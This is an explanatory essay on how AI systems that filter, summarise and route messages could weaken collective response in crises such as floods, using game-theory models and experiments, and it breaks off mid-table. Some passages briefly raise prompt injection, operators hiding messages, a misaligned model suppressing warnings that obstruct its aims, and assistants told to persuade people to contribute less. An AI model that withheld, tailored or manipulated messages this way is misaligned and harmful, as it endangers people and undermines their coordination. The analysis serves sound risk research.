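# AI between people in a crisis: could assistants that filter, summarise and route messages weaken collective response?

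## What does it mean for an AI to stand between people in an emergency?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that filters, ranks, summarises, translates, routes or answers a message on its way from sender to receiver. Spam filters have done a simple version of this for decades. Phones now also answer unknown callers and condense notifications, mail programs sort and summarise inboxes, and some emergency services use AI on incoming calls. Most of the time a mistake has minor consequences, such as a missed lunch. Mistakes matter more in a crisis because it often calls for a collective response, which people arrange by sending each other messages. A collective response is action that works only if enough people or organisations act together and in time.

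In an invented example, a county flood officer emails the clerks, head teachers and care-home managers of a river town at ten past four on a winter afternoon. The officer warns that the water will probably top the embankment by eight and that people should leave the low streets before dark. Several recipients have an assistant that sorts their mail, and because the county sends so many newsletters, the assistant files the warning with them. One clerk sees the email and posts it to the residents' group chat, where eighty people are already complaining about parking. Most of their phones show a summary in place of the unread messages, and it mentions parking and rain. A woman who has read the whole thread rings the old man at number 14. She has never rung him before, so his phone's call screening answers, asks why she is calling and displays a line of text, which he doesn't look at. By half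 past seven she and many others are dialling the emergency number. Software at the call centre helps with triage, sorting calls by urgency to decide which ones staff deal with first, and a call about a neighbour who isn't answering his phone does not sound urgent.

Every server, phone and switchboard in this story works. The county also has cell broadcast, which does not pass through any of the four AI systems. It sends a one-way alert from mobile masts to every compatible phone in an area, without needing phone numbers. This would help a great deal, but it cannot carry replies, such as who has a van, whether the bridge is shut, or whether anyone has seen the man at number 14.

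### Five things that can happen to a message

Communication researchers call some of this AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), define it as communication between people in which an intelligent agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of a communicator. That definition covers a suggested reply or a polished email, but it fits poorly with a filter that leaves the wording alone and puts the message where nobody looks. In the flood town, the filter does as much damage as anything else. A fuller list of what an AI can do to messages between people has five operations.

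| Operation | In the flood town | What the receiver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Call screening never lets the neighbour's call ring | Nothing, or a line of text |
| Delay | The warning turns up in the next morning's digest | A genuine message, too late |
| Rank low | The warning sits beneath the newsletters | A full inbox with the warning somewhere in it |
| Reword | "Leave before dark" becomes "county update on river levels" | A fluent message without the instruction |
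| Give different people different versions | One street reads "leave", the next reads "be ready to leave" | A message that looks complete |

Withholding the warning, burying it and dropping its key sentence are all omission errors, meaning that something the receiver needed was left out, hidden or ranked too low. Delay can do harm even when the whole message eventually arrives. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes how officials were late to report on an act of violence in Southport, England, in 2024, fabricated stories about the attacker's identity quickly filled the gap, and riots followed. The authorities caused that delay themselves, so the case illustrates the harm of late information but is not evidence about AI.

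Sending people different versions of a message can also make it harder for them to act together. Suppose that clearing a blocked culvert takes thirty people. Thirty is then the participation threshold, the number of people who must act for a collective response to succeed. A resident who will turn out only if the others do needs to know that they have read the same warning, and that they know she has. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A system that tailors each person's copy can undo common knowledge even if every copy is true. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, makes the related point that collective action is less likely when a community has no shared belief about the nature of the crisis or about whether a proposed response would work.

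Each assistant in the flood town, whether on a phone or in an inbox, works for one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants that are designed around a single user but end up involving other people. These assistants focus on one user partly because standard chat formats have one slot for human input, and developers train the model to respond to whoever fills it. The resulting harms include exposing one user's stored data to another and mistaking a third party's speech for the user's own. Applying this to floods is an inference, though a small one. A mail sorter that fits one clerk's reading habits would take no account of the eighty households waiting on that clerk.

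The power that comes from handling other people's messages depends on position. A chokepoint is a point that so many messages must pass through that whoever or whatever controls it can affect the whole group. One clerk's mail sorter would not normally be one, but it could become one on an afternoon when only that clerk can reach the residents. The emergency number is a chokepoint by design. A phone maker's summary feature could become one unplanned if most phones in town ran the same model with the same settings, because a single misreading would then affect the same message on all of them at once. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an essay on AI and political power, goes further and describes AI at that scale as a "coordination hub" around which everyone else has to plan. Its examples include drivers' routes and voters' news, which come from ordinary life, so applying the idea to emergencies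 is an analogy.

### Four causes, and why "quietly" matters

The same buried warning can have any of four causes. The simplest is error, as when the sorter mistakes the flood officer's message for a newsletter. An outside attacker could also bury the warning, for instance by prompt injection, which is text placed in a message or document that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. The company that runs the system, or a state with power over that company, could do the same by changing a setting. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might also suppress a message that stood in the way of those aims. This last cause is conjecture for assistants that handle messages in a crisis.

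The old man at number 14 could not tell whether he was facing an error, an attack or a deliberate act by the operator, but the three differ in almost every other way. Errors can happen on any day, although an unusual day may well produce more of them. An attacker can choose when to act but must first gain access, which an operator already has. Better testing should reduce errors but may do nothing about an operator who wants to suppress the message. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of catastrophic AI risk, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly distinguish autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment because these need not share causes or safeguards. They also warn that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the rest of it. For example, proof that summaries drop warnings would be little evidence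 that any government intends to exploit this.

If the phone network had gone down at four, the town would have known within minutes and people would have started knocking on doors. People switch channels when they can see that one has failed, but nothing prompts them to switch when their phones work and display a misleading line. Quiet degradation is a loss of speed, reach or accuracy in communication that users do not recognise as a fault. Silent failure is a fault that leaves a system looking normal to its operators while messages or calls go missing. The county's mail log correctly lists every warning as delivered, so it does not help anyone notice the problem.

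Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, and then intervene. Late or unreliable detection can leave an otherwise effective remedy unused, though they allow for exceptions such as automatic limits that act before anyone has understood the fault. In the flood town, the remedy is to walk down the street, but people lack a reason to do it.

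A remedy must also be free of the original fault. An independent channel is a way to communicate that still works when the main channel, and everything it depends on, has failed or become untrustworthy. A second messaging app on the same phone, with notifications summarised by the same system, would not qualify, because it would fail in a common-cause failure, where one fault disables several channels that people thought were separate.

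### Where the worry comes from

The closest body of research is on epistemic security. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) tied access to reliable information to a society's ability to coordinate collective action in a crisis. They call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess such information. These threats come from "adversaries and blunderers" alike, so they include mistakes as well as deliberate attacks. They also considered the volume of information. Abundant information spreads people's attention thin and makes it harder to get the essential part to everyone who needs it. That is a reason to use filters as well as a reason to worry about them.

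Seger (2023) added in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) that the level of epistemic security a society needs to handle its crises keeps rising. On this account, a society could fall short of that level even if its information got no worse.

The most recent report in this line is Seger's *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), which the British think tank Demos published in January with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. In September 2025 the two bodies convened 30 experts from industry, academia and government, who developed four invented crises and mapped how each might unfold. In one, hostile states talk down British banks until depositors panic. In another, deepfakes falsely blame a minority for a far-right chemical attack. In a third, corrupted digital records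 and unverifiable evidence break the legal system. In the fourth, a foreign technology superpower uses its control of digital infrastructure as leverage and cripples essential services. This last scenario is the closest to the problem of AI intermediaries, because the harm comes from whoever controls the infrastructure. The other three mostly involve people receiving false or corrupted material, which is a different problem from messages failing to reach them.

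Exercises like these are useful for exploring uncertainty. *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of how the British government assesses national risks, recommends scenario-building for this purpose. It also recommends "red teaming", where a group thinks like an attacker, to find aspects of a risk that planners would otherwise miss. The Demos and CETaS experts used their maps to look for places where intervention would help across all four crises, and found seven, including crisis protocols for online platforms, AI risk management and the revival of local news.

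Scenarios cannot establish how likely an event is. The bank-run story has roughly five steps, and Seger can point to precedents for several of them, including false rumours on WhatsApp in 2019 that led customers of the solvent Metro Bank to withdraw money. But the full sequence is much less likely than any single step. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. Seger writes that the crash has not happened only because the right factors have not yet aligned, but the same could be said of any disaster that has not occurred.

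Seger also describes similar earlier exercises as predictive, because they anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics resembling the Southport riots. *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), in the newsletter Distillations/Constellations, dates the pandemic scenario to 2018, before COVID-19. But pandemics were already on government risk lists, and CSER's account of the 2020 report lists six scenarios, including economic collapse and ethnic cleansing. Judging how well the exercises predicted events would also require counting the scenarios that did not happen.

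*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could slowly lose influence without any machine plotting to take it. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, states and markets depend less on people, and that dependence is a large part of what has kept those institutions roughly in line with human wishes. People might be expected to notice and organise against this, but AI may also give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which "might make coordination amongst humans more difficult" and so weaken the resistance. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to meet more of their culture through AI systems that select and interpret it for them, and they expect opting out to become difficult once most others have opted in. They grant that this is not obviously bad in itself. The coordination claim is one step in a long conditional argument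 about culture and politics over years, so it doesn't directly address a flood that lasts an evening, when even a town with a lively political life could miss the message.

Sienicki and Sienicki, whose October 2026 paper deals more directly with emergencies, argue that a society may keep its equipment, expertise and knowledge and still lose the ability to mobilise them where they matter. They represent this ability as a quantity that changes over time, and suggest that a crisis may become harder to manage as it falls, if other conditions are comparable. They acknowledge that the quantity is not a calibrated index, because it combines communication, working institutions, reliable information and practical coordination, which an empirical study would have to examine separately. The feedback loop they describe is more useful. A communications failure hinders emergency coordination, which delays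 repairs and so prolongs the failure. Quiet degradation could make the first pass through this loop worse, because people won't send a repair crew to a network that appears to be working.

### What the same position is good for

Even without assistants, people in the flood town would miss some messages, because emails get overlooked in crowded inboxes. A good filter would have put the flood officer's message at the top. Rewording can also help. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) recounts earlier work by Argyle and colleagues in which a language model rephrased messages in political discussions to be more polite and to acknowledge the other side. Partners rated the conversations more highly, and their policy positions did not systematically shift.

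MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CrisisChat*, a prototype chatbot for people who need shelter in a disaster, is designed to coordinate their choices. Families often choose a shelter independently, and existing shelter finders typically direct each of them to the nearest one, regardless of how many others are heading there. CrisisChat uses flood predictions and demographic data to estimate where people will go, then directs each user to a shelter that balances the journey against the crowding it expects across the whole network. Neighbours would struggle to work this out by texting one another. The project is still seeking follow-on funding, and the laboratory's description gives no trial results, so the benefit is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

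CrisisChat would also deliberately give different people different answers. It may direct two neighbours who ask the same question to different shelters, and neither can tell from the screen whether the longer drive is due to crowding, a bad forecast or somebody's interference. The developers also want residents to be able to report flooding or impassable roads to the system, which would validate the reports and escalate them to emergency managers. Emma McDaniel, who leads the project team, calls the lack of trusted two-way communication with emergency managers a well-known problem. This feature could ease it, but would also place one more AI system between residents and the people who can send help.

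More accurate information can make people communicate less honestly. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026) models two workers who each know their local conditions and have a private preference about how hard to push. A more precise forecast of the project's overall state helps both of them adapt. But when the outlook is good enough, a worker with a moderate preference gains by claiming a stronger one, because the claim changes what the coworker does. The reports they use to coordinate then become less informative. Where coordination matters relatively little to the firm, it can do better by giving both workers a coarser forecast. This is a mathematical result about a workplace, and it is not known whether households competing for shelter places would exaggerate their needs in the same way.

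## How few lost messages does it take for a group to fail?

Suppose the flood officer needs 60 people to raise the embankment with sandbags before dark, and calls 100 volunteers. Each person who gets the call has a 70% chance of coming, whatever the others do. If all 100 get the call, 70 will come on average, ten more than the job needs.

Let *e* be the share of calls that go missing. Each volunteer then comes with probability *p* = 0.7 × (1 − *e*), and the binomial distribution gives the chance that at least 60 of the 100 turn up:

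P(at least 60) = the sum, for *k* from 60 to 100, of C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*)

Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 100. The chance of success is about 99% if every call arrives, 77% if 10% of the calls go missing, 24% if 20% do, and about 2% if 30% do. Average turnout falls much more gradually, from 70 to 63, 56 and 49. Turnout on a given evening is usually within about five people of its average, so a drop in the average from ten above the requirement to four below it turns near-certain success into probable failure. A turnout of 56 would look slightly poor to the officer, who could not tell from it that 20 calls had gone missing.

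This assumes each call fails independently. Calls can also fail together, for instance because 20 volunteers use the same provider or all 100 phones run the same summary feature.

| Calls lost on average | Each call fails separately | Blocks of 20 fail together | All 100 fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 65% | 89% |
| 20% | 24% | 40% | 79% |

Clumping can therefore help or hurt, depending on the loss rate. At 10%, scattered failures usually leave enough people, but the loss of one block of 20 usually doesn't. At 20%, scattered failures use up the margin on most evenings, whereas clumped failures leave some evenings unaffected. If all the calls fail together, the job succeeds almost every time the system works. An empty embankment is also much easier to notice than one with only 56 people.

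### People who wait to see who else goes

The volunteers so far have ignored one another, but people often look to see who else is going before they commit. Granovetter (1978) modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* by giving each person a threshold, the proportion of the group she would have to see join before she did. Here it is called a personal threshold, to distinguish it from the participation threshold, which belongs to the task.

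Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the crowd is almost identical, but nobody follows the first person and there is only one rioter.

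A missing message can create the same kind of gap. Suppose the sandbag volunteers have these thresholds, and each starts work only after getting the call and seeing enough others working. If the call to the volunteer with threshold 40 goes missing, the 40 people with lower thresholds start, but the next person needs to see 41 others working, so turnout stops at 40. If one call chosen at random goes missing, turnout is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the chance of getting at least 60 people falls from 100% to 40%. With two missing calls, it falls to about 16%.

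Few real crowds have such neatly spaced thresholds, but Granovetter's general rule covers any spacing. Let F(*x*) be the share of people whose personal threshold is *x* or less. If a share *r* of the group has joined, the share one round later will be F(*r*), and the process stops where F(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied the rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the curve is narrow, only a handful of people join, rising to about six as it widens. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the final number jumps to nearly 100. The average willingness to act is the same on both sides of the jump, which is why Granovetter's paper moved attention from average interest in collective behaviour to its distribution, as Macy and Evtushenko point out in *Threshold Models Revised*.

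Whether someone joins can also depend on who they can see has joined. Granovetter considers someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 people have joined. She would hold back if she gave everyone equal weight. But suppose she knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those have joined, and she counts each friend twice. She then perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. An accurate group chat summary that reported "48 people are going" without names would keep her at home. Applying the example to summaries is an inference, since Granovetter was writing about crowds whose members could see each other.

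Seeing other people can also make up for a lost message. A volunteer who missed a call for help because their phone gave it low priority may look out of the window, see neighbours carrying shovels and go to ask what is happening, without an AI intermediary. Visible action therefore makes a group less fragile when people learn from it what they missed on their phones, although it makes the group more fragile when people wait for one another to act.

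Granovetter's models also show that a poor turnout is not necessarily a sign of sabotage. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% will contain exactly one starter but nobody ready to follow. Just over half of such crowds therefore end with one participant or none, even without interference.

### The Electronic Mail Game

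Two pump crews on opposite banks of a river at night cannot see each other and can rely only on messages. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed this kind of problem in 1989 and called it the Electronic Mail Game. *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (De Jaegher, 2007) presents the game as two people arranging a trip to the cinema, and the same payoffs fit the pump crews.

Ines and Tom lead crews on the north and south banks, respectively, and only Ines can read the river gauge. On most nights there is no flood, and both crews do best to stay at their ordinary work. In a flood, both should go to the pumps, which work only as a pair, so a crew that goes alone takes a risk for nothing.

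| | Both stay | One crew goes alone | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | Each gains M | The crew that goes loses L, the other gets 0 | 0 |
| Flood | 0 | The crew that goes loses L, the other gets 0 | Each gains M |

L is larger than M, and floods happen less than half the time. When the gauge shows a flood, Ines's computer automatically sends a message to Tom's. His automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability *e* of going missing, and the exchange stops when one does. Ines and Tom can each see how many messages their own computer has sent. If *e* is 1%, the two computers send 100 messages in total on average.

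Assume that Ines stays put when there is no flood. If Tom's screen shows nothing, either there is no flood, or there is one and the first message was lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the ordinary state, here no flood, a probability of 0.51 and the other state 0.49. On those figures, with *e* at 1%, Tom should be 99% sure that there is no flood. He therefore expects Ines to stay put, and does the same.

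Now suppose that Ines has seen the flood, and that her computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message went missing, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and Tom's confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that her own message is the missing one is therefore

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1 / (2 − *e*)

The chance that Ines's message went missing is always more than one half, because a confirmation can go missing only if the message before it arrived. With *e* at 1%, it is 50.25%. If her message went missing, Tom's screen shows nothing and he stays put. Suppose M is 1 and L is 2. If Ines goes to the pumps, she has slightly more than an even chance of losing 2 and slightly less than an even chance of gaining 1, an expected loss of about 0.5. She loses nothing by staying, so she stays.

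Tom faces the same problem after receiving one message and sending one confirmation. With probability 1/(2 − *e*), his confirmation was lost. In that case Ines has had no reply and, as the last step showed, she stays put, so he does too. His choice determines what Ines does after two messages, which determines what Tom does after two, and so on. They never go to the pumps together in a flood, however many messages get through. After a hundred messages, both know about the flood, and each knows that the other knows, dozens of levels deep, but they still lack common knowledge.

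The argument depends on how much Ines would lose by going alone. Her odds of finding Tom at the pumps are (1 − *e*) to 1 at best, so if L were smaller than (1 − *e*) × M, she could sensibly go after a single unconfirmed message. Many emergency decisions meet this condition. For example, a family that leaves a low street while the neighbours stay loses an evening. But if a crew goes into fast water without its partner, someone could die.

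### Why people manage anyway

Hardly anyone would leave the pumps idle after a hundred confirmations. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) changed the set-up so that people choose whether to send messages and are slightly worse off for each one they send. This version has several stable outcomes. In one, a single message is enough, and the crews go whenever it arrives. Outcomes with longer strings of confirmations are also stable, because if Ines expects Tom to wait for five messages, she has reason to wait as well.

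Waiting for another confirmation makes an arrangement less likely to work, because one more message has to arrive. If 10% of messages go missing, an arrangement that needs one message works 90% of the time, one that needs two works 81% of the time, and one that needs ten works 35% of the time. De Jaegher finds that the efficient arrangements use either a single message or a message and one confirmation. Whoever sends last takes the risk, since no reply will show whether that message arrived. With M at 1 and L at 2, Ines should accept the risk as long as fewer than a third of messages go missing.

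De Jaegher also argues that the long chains would not last if people could write out of turn. An unprompted "OK" takes some effort, and nobody would send one unless they meant to go, so the receiver should read it as an attempt to rescue the plan. This reasoning weakens if an assistant can send "on my way" with no effort from its user. An automatic acknowledgement shows only that a machine received the message, as the confirmations did in Rubinstein's game. De Jaegher was writing about people, so this paragraph extends his argument by applying it to assistants.

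Laboratory evidence supports the common-sense view. Sefton and Yavaş tested a different game that also requires many layers of reasoning, and their results were consistent with people following such arguments for only a limited number of steps. Somebody who stops after two or three steps would go to the pumps. However, the same paper describes coordination failures as prevalent in experiments where the best joint outcome requires the riskier choice, so shallow reasoning does not guarantee success. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that the paradox persists with more realistic timing, and in groups of more than two people who meet publicly but never all at once.

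In an ordinary emergency, people's decisions probably depend on the loss rate they believe in. If residents came to think that assistants bury more than a third of urgent messages, those with payoffs like Ines's would have good reason to stay put after an unconfirmed warning, even on an evening when every message arrived.

### Why a siren differs from a hundred emails

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2002) gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but not whether the others know. If one student says so aloud, everyone in the room hears it and sees the others hear it.

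The political scientist Michael Chwe built a theory of public events on this difference. In *Rational Ritual* (2001) he argued that ceremonies, rallies and widely watched broadcasts help people coordinate because each person in the audience knows that the others are watching too. In an example from his work on social networks, four people stand at the corners of a square, each willing to act if at least three people act in total. Each can talk only to the two neighbours along the sides, and learns that both are willing. Counting themselves, everyone therefore knows of three willing people, which is enough. But the person at the first corner also has to predict whether her neighbour at the second corner will act, and that depends partly on the person at the third corner, whom she knows nothing about. Everyone is in the same position, so nobody acts. If three of the four could all talk to one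 another, those three would act.

A hundred separate emails leave the flood town in much the same position as the square, because each resident can read the warning without learning whether anybody else has. A siren avoids this problem, and so does cell broadcast if people know that every phone in the area has just sounded. An AI summary on each phone makes the problem worse, because nobody can be sure what the neighbours' phones displayed. The problem doesn't affect residents who will leave whatever their neighbours do.

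In a closely related formal model, Coles and Shorrer (2012, *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*) found that several players may be able to coordinate when their messages tend to arrive or fail together. A player who receives a message can then be more confident that the others received theirs. This is another reason to prefer a warning that usually reaches everybody or nobody over one that reaches an unpredictable four-fifths of the town.

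### A sender who chooses what people learn

Someone who controls a chokepoint can choose which messages go missing. Suppose half of the 100 sandbag volunteers are keen and come with probability 0.95 when called, and the other half with probability 0.45. Average turnout is still 70. If 20 calls go missing at random, the chance of getting at least 60 people is about 16%. If somebody blocks the calls to 20 of the keen volunteers, the chance is about 1%. In Granovetter's square, blocking one call, to the person who would have started, would be enough to make the group fail.

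A sender can also prevent joint action without blocking any messages. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva explain in *On Information Design in Games* that disclosing information changes what people believe about the facts and about each other's beliefs. Both kinds of belief affect whether a group acts. The study of how to choose such disclosures is called information design.

The standard example is a bank run. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, consider a policymaker who wants to keep depositors from running. She assumes they will run whenever running would be reasonable, even if staying would be too. The following example uses invented numbers to show how her announcements can work. A bank is equally likely to be doomed, shaky or sound. A doomed bank fails and a sound one survives whatever depositors do, while a shaky one fails only if they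 run. A depositor who stays gains 3 if the bank survives and loses 2 if it fails, and one who withdraws gets 0.

If the policymaker announces that the bank is shaky, each depositor has reason to run if the others do, and the bank can fail. Suppose she instead announces only "pass" or "fail", and passes both shaky and sound banks. A depositor who hears "pass" thinks the bank is equally likely to be shaky or sound. Even if everyone else ran, staying would earn an average of ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5, which is better than withdrawing. So every depositor stays, and the shaky bank survives because the announcement was vague.

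In Inostroza and Pavan's full model, depositors also have private information. The announcement directly persuades the more optimistic depositors to stay, and the others stay because they expect the optimists to. Inostroza and Pavan prove that the best policy always leads everyone to take the same action, though depositors cannot tell whether others are acting because the bank is strong or because of what they expect each other to do. A pass-or-fail announcement is best under certain conditions, mainly that no announcement can reverse which depositors are more optimistic.

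Preventing a bank run is usually a good thing, but someone could use the same method to keep sandbag volunteers at home. They could send the label "no action required" both on evenings when the embankment will hold anyway and on evenings when it needs 60 people. If the harmless evenings were common enough, it would be reasonable for residents to believe the label. This is an analogy, and no source documents anyone doing this with flood warnings.

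*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) models a sender who is openly hostile to the group: a regime that citizens can overthrow only if enough of them take part. Citizens are unsure how strong the regime is, and its propaganda makes it look stronger. They are rational and know about the propaganda, but they can't tell exactly how much there is, so on average they discount what they hear by too little. If each signal is precise enough, the regime becomes harder to overthrow, because citizens put more weight on signals the regime has distorted. More sources of information tend to help citizens, since the regime must use resources to manipulate each one, unless it can control many sources with little more than it needs to control one. A single assistant that summarises every app on a phone could plausibly make that possible, though Edmond's model is not about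 AI.

Access to an honest source may not be enough. According to the 2007 working paper *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change*, the regime's advantage persists even when individuals have high-quality private information that the regime has not manipulated. A resident with an accurate river gauge would know about the flood, but she would still have to guess what everyone else had concluded from their phones.

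These results need assumptions that may not hold for an AI intermediary. In Inostroza and Pavan's model, the policymaker commits in advance to a rule for what she will announce, and depositors understand that rule. People in these models also act without first comparing the information they have received, whereas two neighbours could expose a tailored message in seconds by comparing phones. And the company behind an assistant controls only part of what a town sees and hears. But the models understate the danger in one respect. Edmond's citizens know that somebody is trying to mislead them and still fail, while a resident who doesn't suspect her inbox would not discount its messages at all.

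### What slack buys

In all of these models, groups are fragile only when they have little slack above their participation threshold. If the officer called 130 volunteers instead of 100, the chance of getting 60 people would return to 99% even with a fifth of the calls missing. If the job needed 50 people instead of 60, the original 100 calls would still succeed about 90% of the time at that loss rate. The models take the threshold as given, so finding out how close real groups are to it requires experiments and records of past emergencies.

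When people wait for one another to act, spare early movers protect the group against lost messages. Suppose two volunteers, instead of one, have each personal threshold from 0 to 49. If any single call goes missing, the group loses only one person, because the other volunteer with the same threshold keeps the chain going. Extra messages can also help. *Beneficial long communication in the multiplayer electronic mail game* (De Jaegher, 2015) showed that larger groups can settle on needing only a few of the confirmations available to them. Making more confirmations available can then raise the chance that they act, whereas with two players it lowers that chance.

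Spare volunteers protect a group against scattered losses, and to some extent against targeted ones, because whoever is blocking calls has to block more of them. They don't protect against a common-cause failure. If the same system handles all 130 calls and files them all with the newsletters, calling the extra 30 people won't bring anyone else to the embankment.

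## What happened when researchers changed what groups were told?

In the threshold models, people respond to each message in a fixed way, but real people also guess, reassure one another and wait. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (Shirado, Crawford and Christakis, 2020) describes a game in which players could do all of this. The researchers recruited 2,480 people online and put them in 108 networked groups of 10 to 60, while another 168 people played alone. Each player had to decide whether to pay to escape a disaster that might not happen.

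### A disaster game with two buttons

Each player started with $2 and could pay $1 to leave at any moment. In half of the sessions a disaster struck when the game ended, and anyone still playing lost everything. Players who escaped that loss also earned 10 cents for every other group member who had chosen correctly, so they had a reason to tell each other the truth.

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
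| Leave | $1, plus 10 cents for each other player who left | $1, plus 10 cents for each other player who stayed |
| Stay | $0 | $2, plus 10 cents for each other player who stayed |

If a disaster has a 50% chance of striking, staying and leaving both pay $1 on average before the bonus, so the bonus makes leaving the better choice. But Shirado and colleagues told players only that a disaster "may or may not strike", so a player who assumed disasters were rare could reasonably stay.

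One player in each group, the informant, knew in advance whether the disaster was coming. The informant's four neighbours in the network knew who the informant was, while everyone else knew only that some players had accurate information. Players could press "Safe" or "Danger", which turned their marker blue or red on their neighbours' screens for five seconds. Players who left could no longer send signals, and their neighbours did not see them go. An informant who wanted to keep warning people therefore had to stay in danger, without knowing that the game would end after 75 seconds.

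Of the 152 uninformed people who played alone, 65 (43%) left. When a disaster struck, every type of network did worse than these isolated players except small ring-shaped networks of 10 or 20 people, in which a player's neighbours tend to be each other's neighbours too. Results in those small networks were statistically indistinguishable from those of the isolated players. When no disaster was coming, every type of network had fewer needless evacuations than the isolated players did. Over both kinds of session, people in 20-person groups chose correctly 55% or 63% of the time, depending on the shape of the network, compared with 52% for people on their own. Those in the groups who left took longer to do so, 30 to 32 seconds on average compared with 23 seconds for isolated players.

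When a disaster was coming, fewer players escaped because false reassurance spread. Within ten seconds of the start, about 40% of the players in a 20-person group were signalling "Safe" even though the informant knew that a disaster was on its way. In separate classroom sessions with about 160 people, some said they had heard nothing, taken that as good news and told their neighbours that all was well. An informant might also press "Danger", pause, and press it again to make sure that people were paying attention, but some neighbours took this for doubt and didn't pass the warning on. An AI intermediary that delayed a message for a few seconds could plausibly create the same impression, though the experiment did not include one.

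Shirado and colleagues estimate that each "Safe" signal on a player's screen cut the rate of leaving by about 40%. These effects multiply in their model, so "Safe" signals from three neighbours would cut the rate to about a fifth. One "Danger" signal had a stronger effect than one "Safe" signal, but players sent fewer "Danger" signals.

In a 20-person group facing a disaster, players would have earned $2.90 each if everyone had left, but they averaged $0.47. The paper attributes the missing $2.43 to miscommunication. That looks too high, because most of the people who could not communicate at all also stayed. If the informant and 43% of the other 19 players had left, the average would have been about $0.85. On that comparison, being able to signal to each other cost players roughly 40 cents each.

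In follow-up sessions, players could either keep signalling after they had left or see which of their neighbours had gone. This helped more people escape real disasters in networks with random links, but in ring-shaped networks it led more people to leave when there was no disaster. Even then, people in networks left less often overall than people deciding alone. Seeing neighbours with shovels may therefore protect less against lost messages than the threshold models suggest.

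The players were strangers with $2 at stake, and they had no way to explain why they thought they were safe. *Study Questions Benefits of Social Networks in Disasters* (Spice, 2020) reports that Shirado had expected the networks to help. He called the game too simple and planned versions in which the same people play several times and can learn whom to trust. When he used the game in his university classes, about 70% of one group of students chose wrongly, including one who had argued beforehand that no one had any reason to.

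### When fewer messages would be better

An earlier experiment had also found that more communication can make a group respond worse. In *Some Effects of Communication Restraints on Problem-Solving Behavior* (1964), groups whose members could not write to each other between trials did best at their task. Groups whose members could write if they wished came second, and groups whose members had to write to every partner came last, which the researchers had not expected.

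The number of people a message reaches also matters. *Does communication help people coordinate?* describes a game in which 20 players had to settle on the same option while seeing only their neighbours' choices. Agreement became more likely when all the players could write to each other, but not when only neighbours could. That fits the argument for sirens and cell broadcast.

Some filtering could help in a crisis. Playing alone is like having a very crude filter that blocks every message, and it led to both more escapes and more false alarms. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a flood, a town might accept many needless evacuations to prevent one death.

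A better filter would remove only unfounded reassurance. In the flood town, it would show the message from the woman who has just read the river gauge above forty messages from people who think the river looks fine from home. The filter would need to know who has first-hand information, and in Shirado's game only the informant's neighbours knew that. It would also have to keep well-founded reassurance, because "Safe" signals prevented a lot of unnecessary evacuation in the sessions without a disaster. A hostile operator could use the same ability to recognise important messages to find and hide them.

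### Assistants that argued for giving less

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested AI assistants directly in a game with something like a participation threshold. They recruited 1,283 people for 307 games about an invented flood. Groups usually had five players, and each game had five rounds. Each round, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. If the pool held at least six tokens per player, the group prevented the flood and everyone kept the tokens they had not contributed. If it held fewer, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost their tokens for that round.

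Players in the control groups just chose an amount to contribute. In other groups, players made a first pledge before their final choice. In between, they either read a short fixed message encouraging large contributions or chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds. Møller and colleagues instructed some assistants to encourage larger contributions and others to encourage smaller ones. Half of the AI versions personalised their arguments based on the player's score on a test of concern for other people's gains.

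| What players received | Average contribution (tokens) | Floods prevented, out of 5 rounds | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
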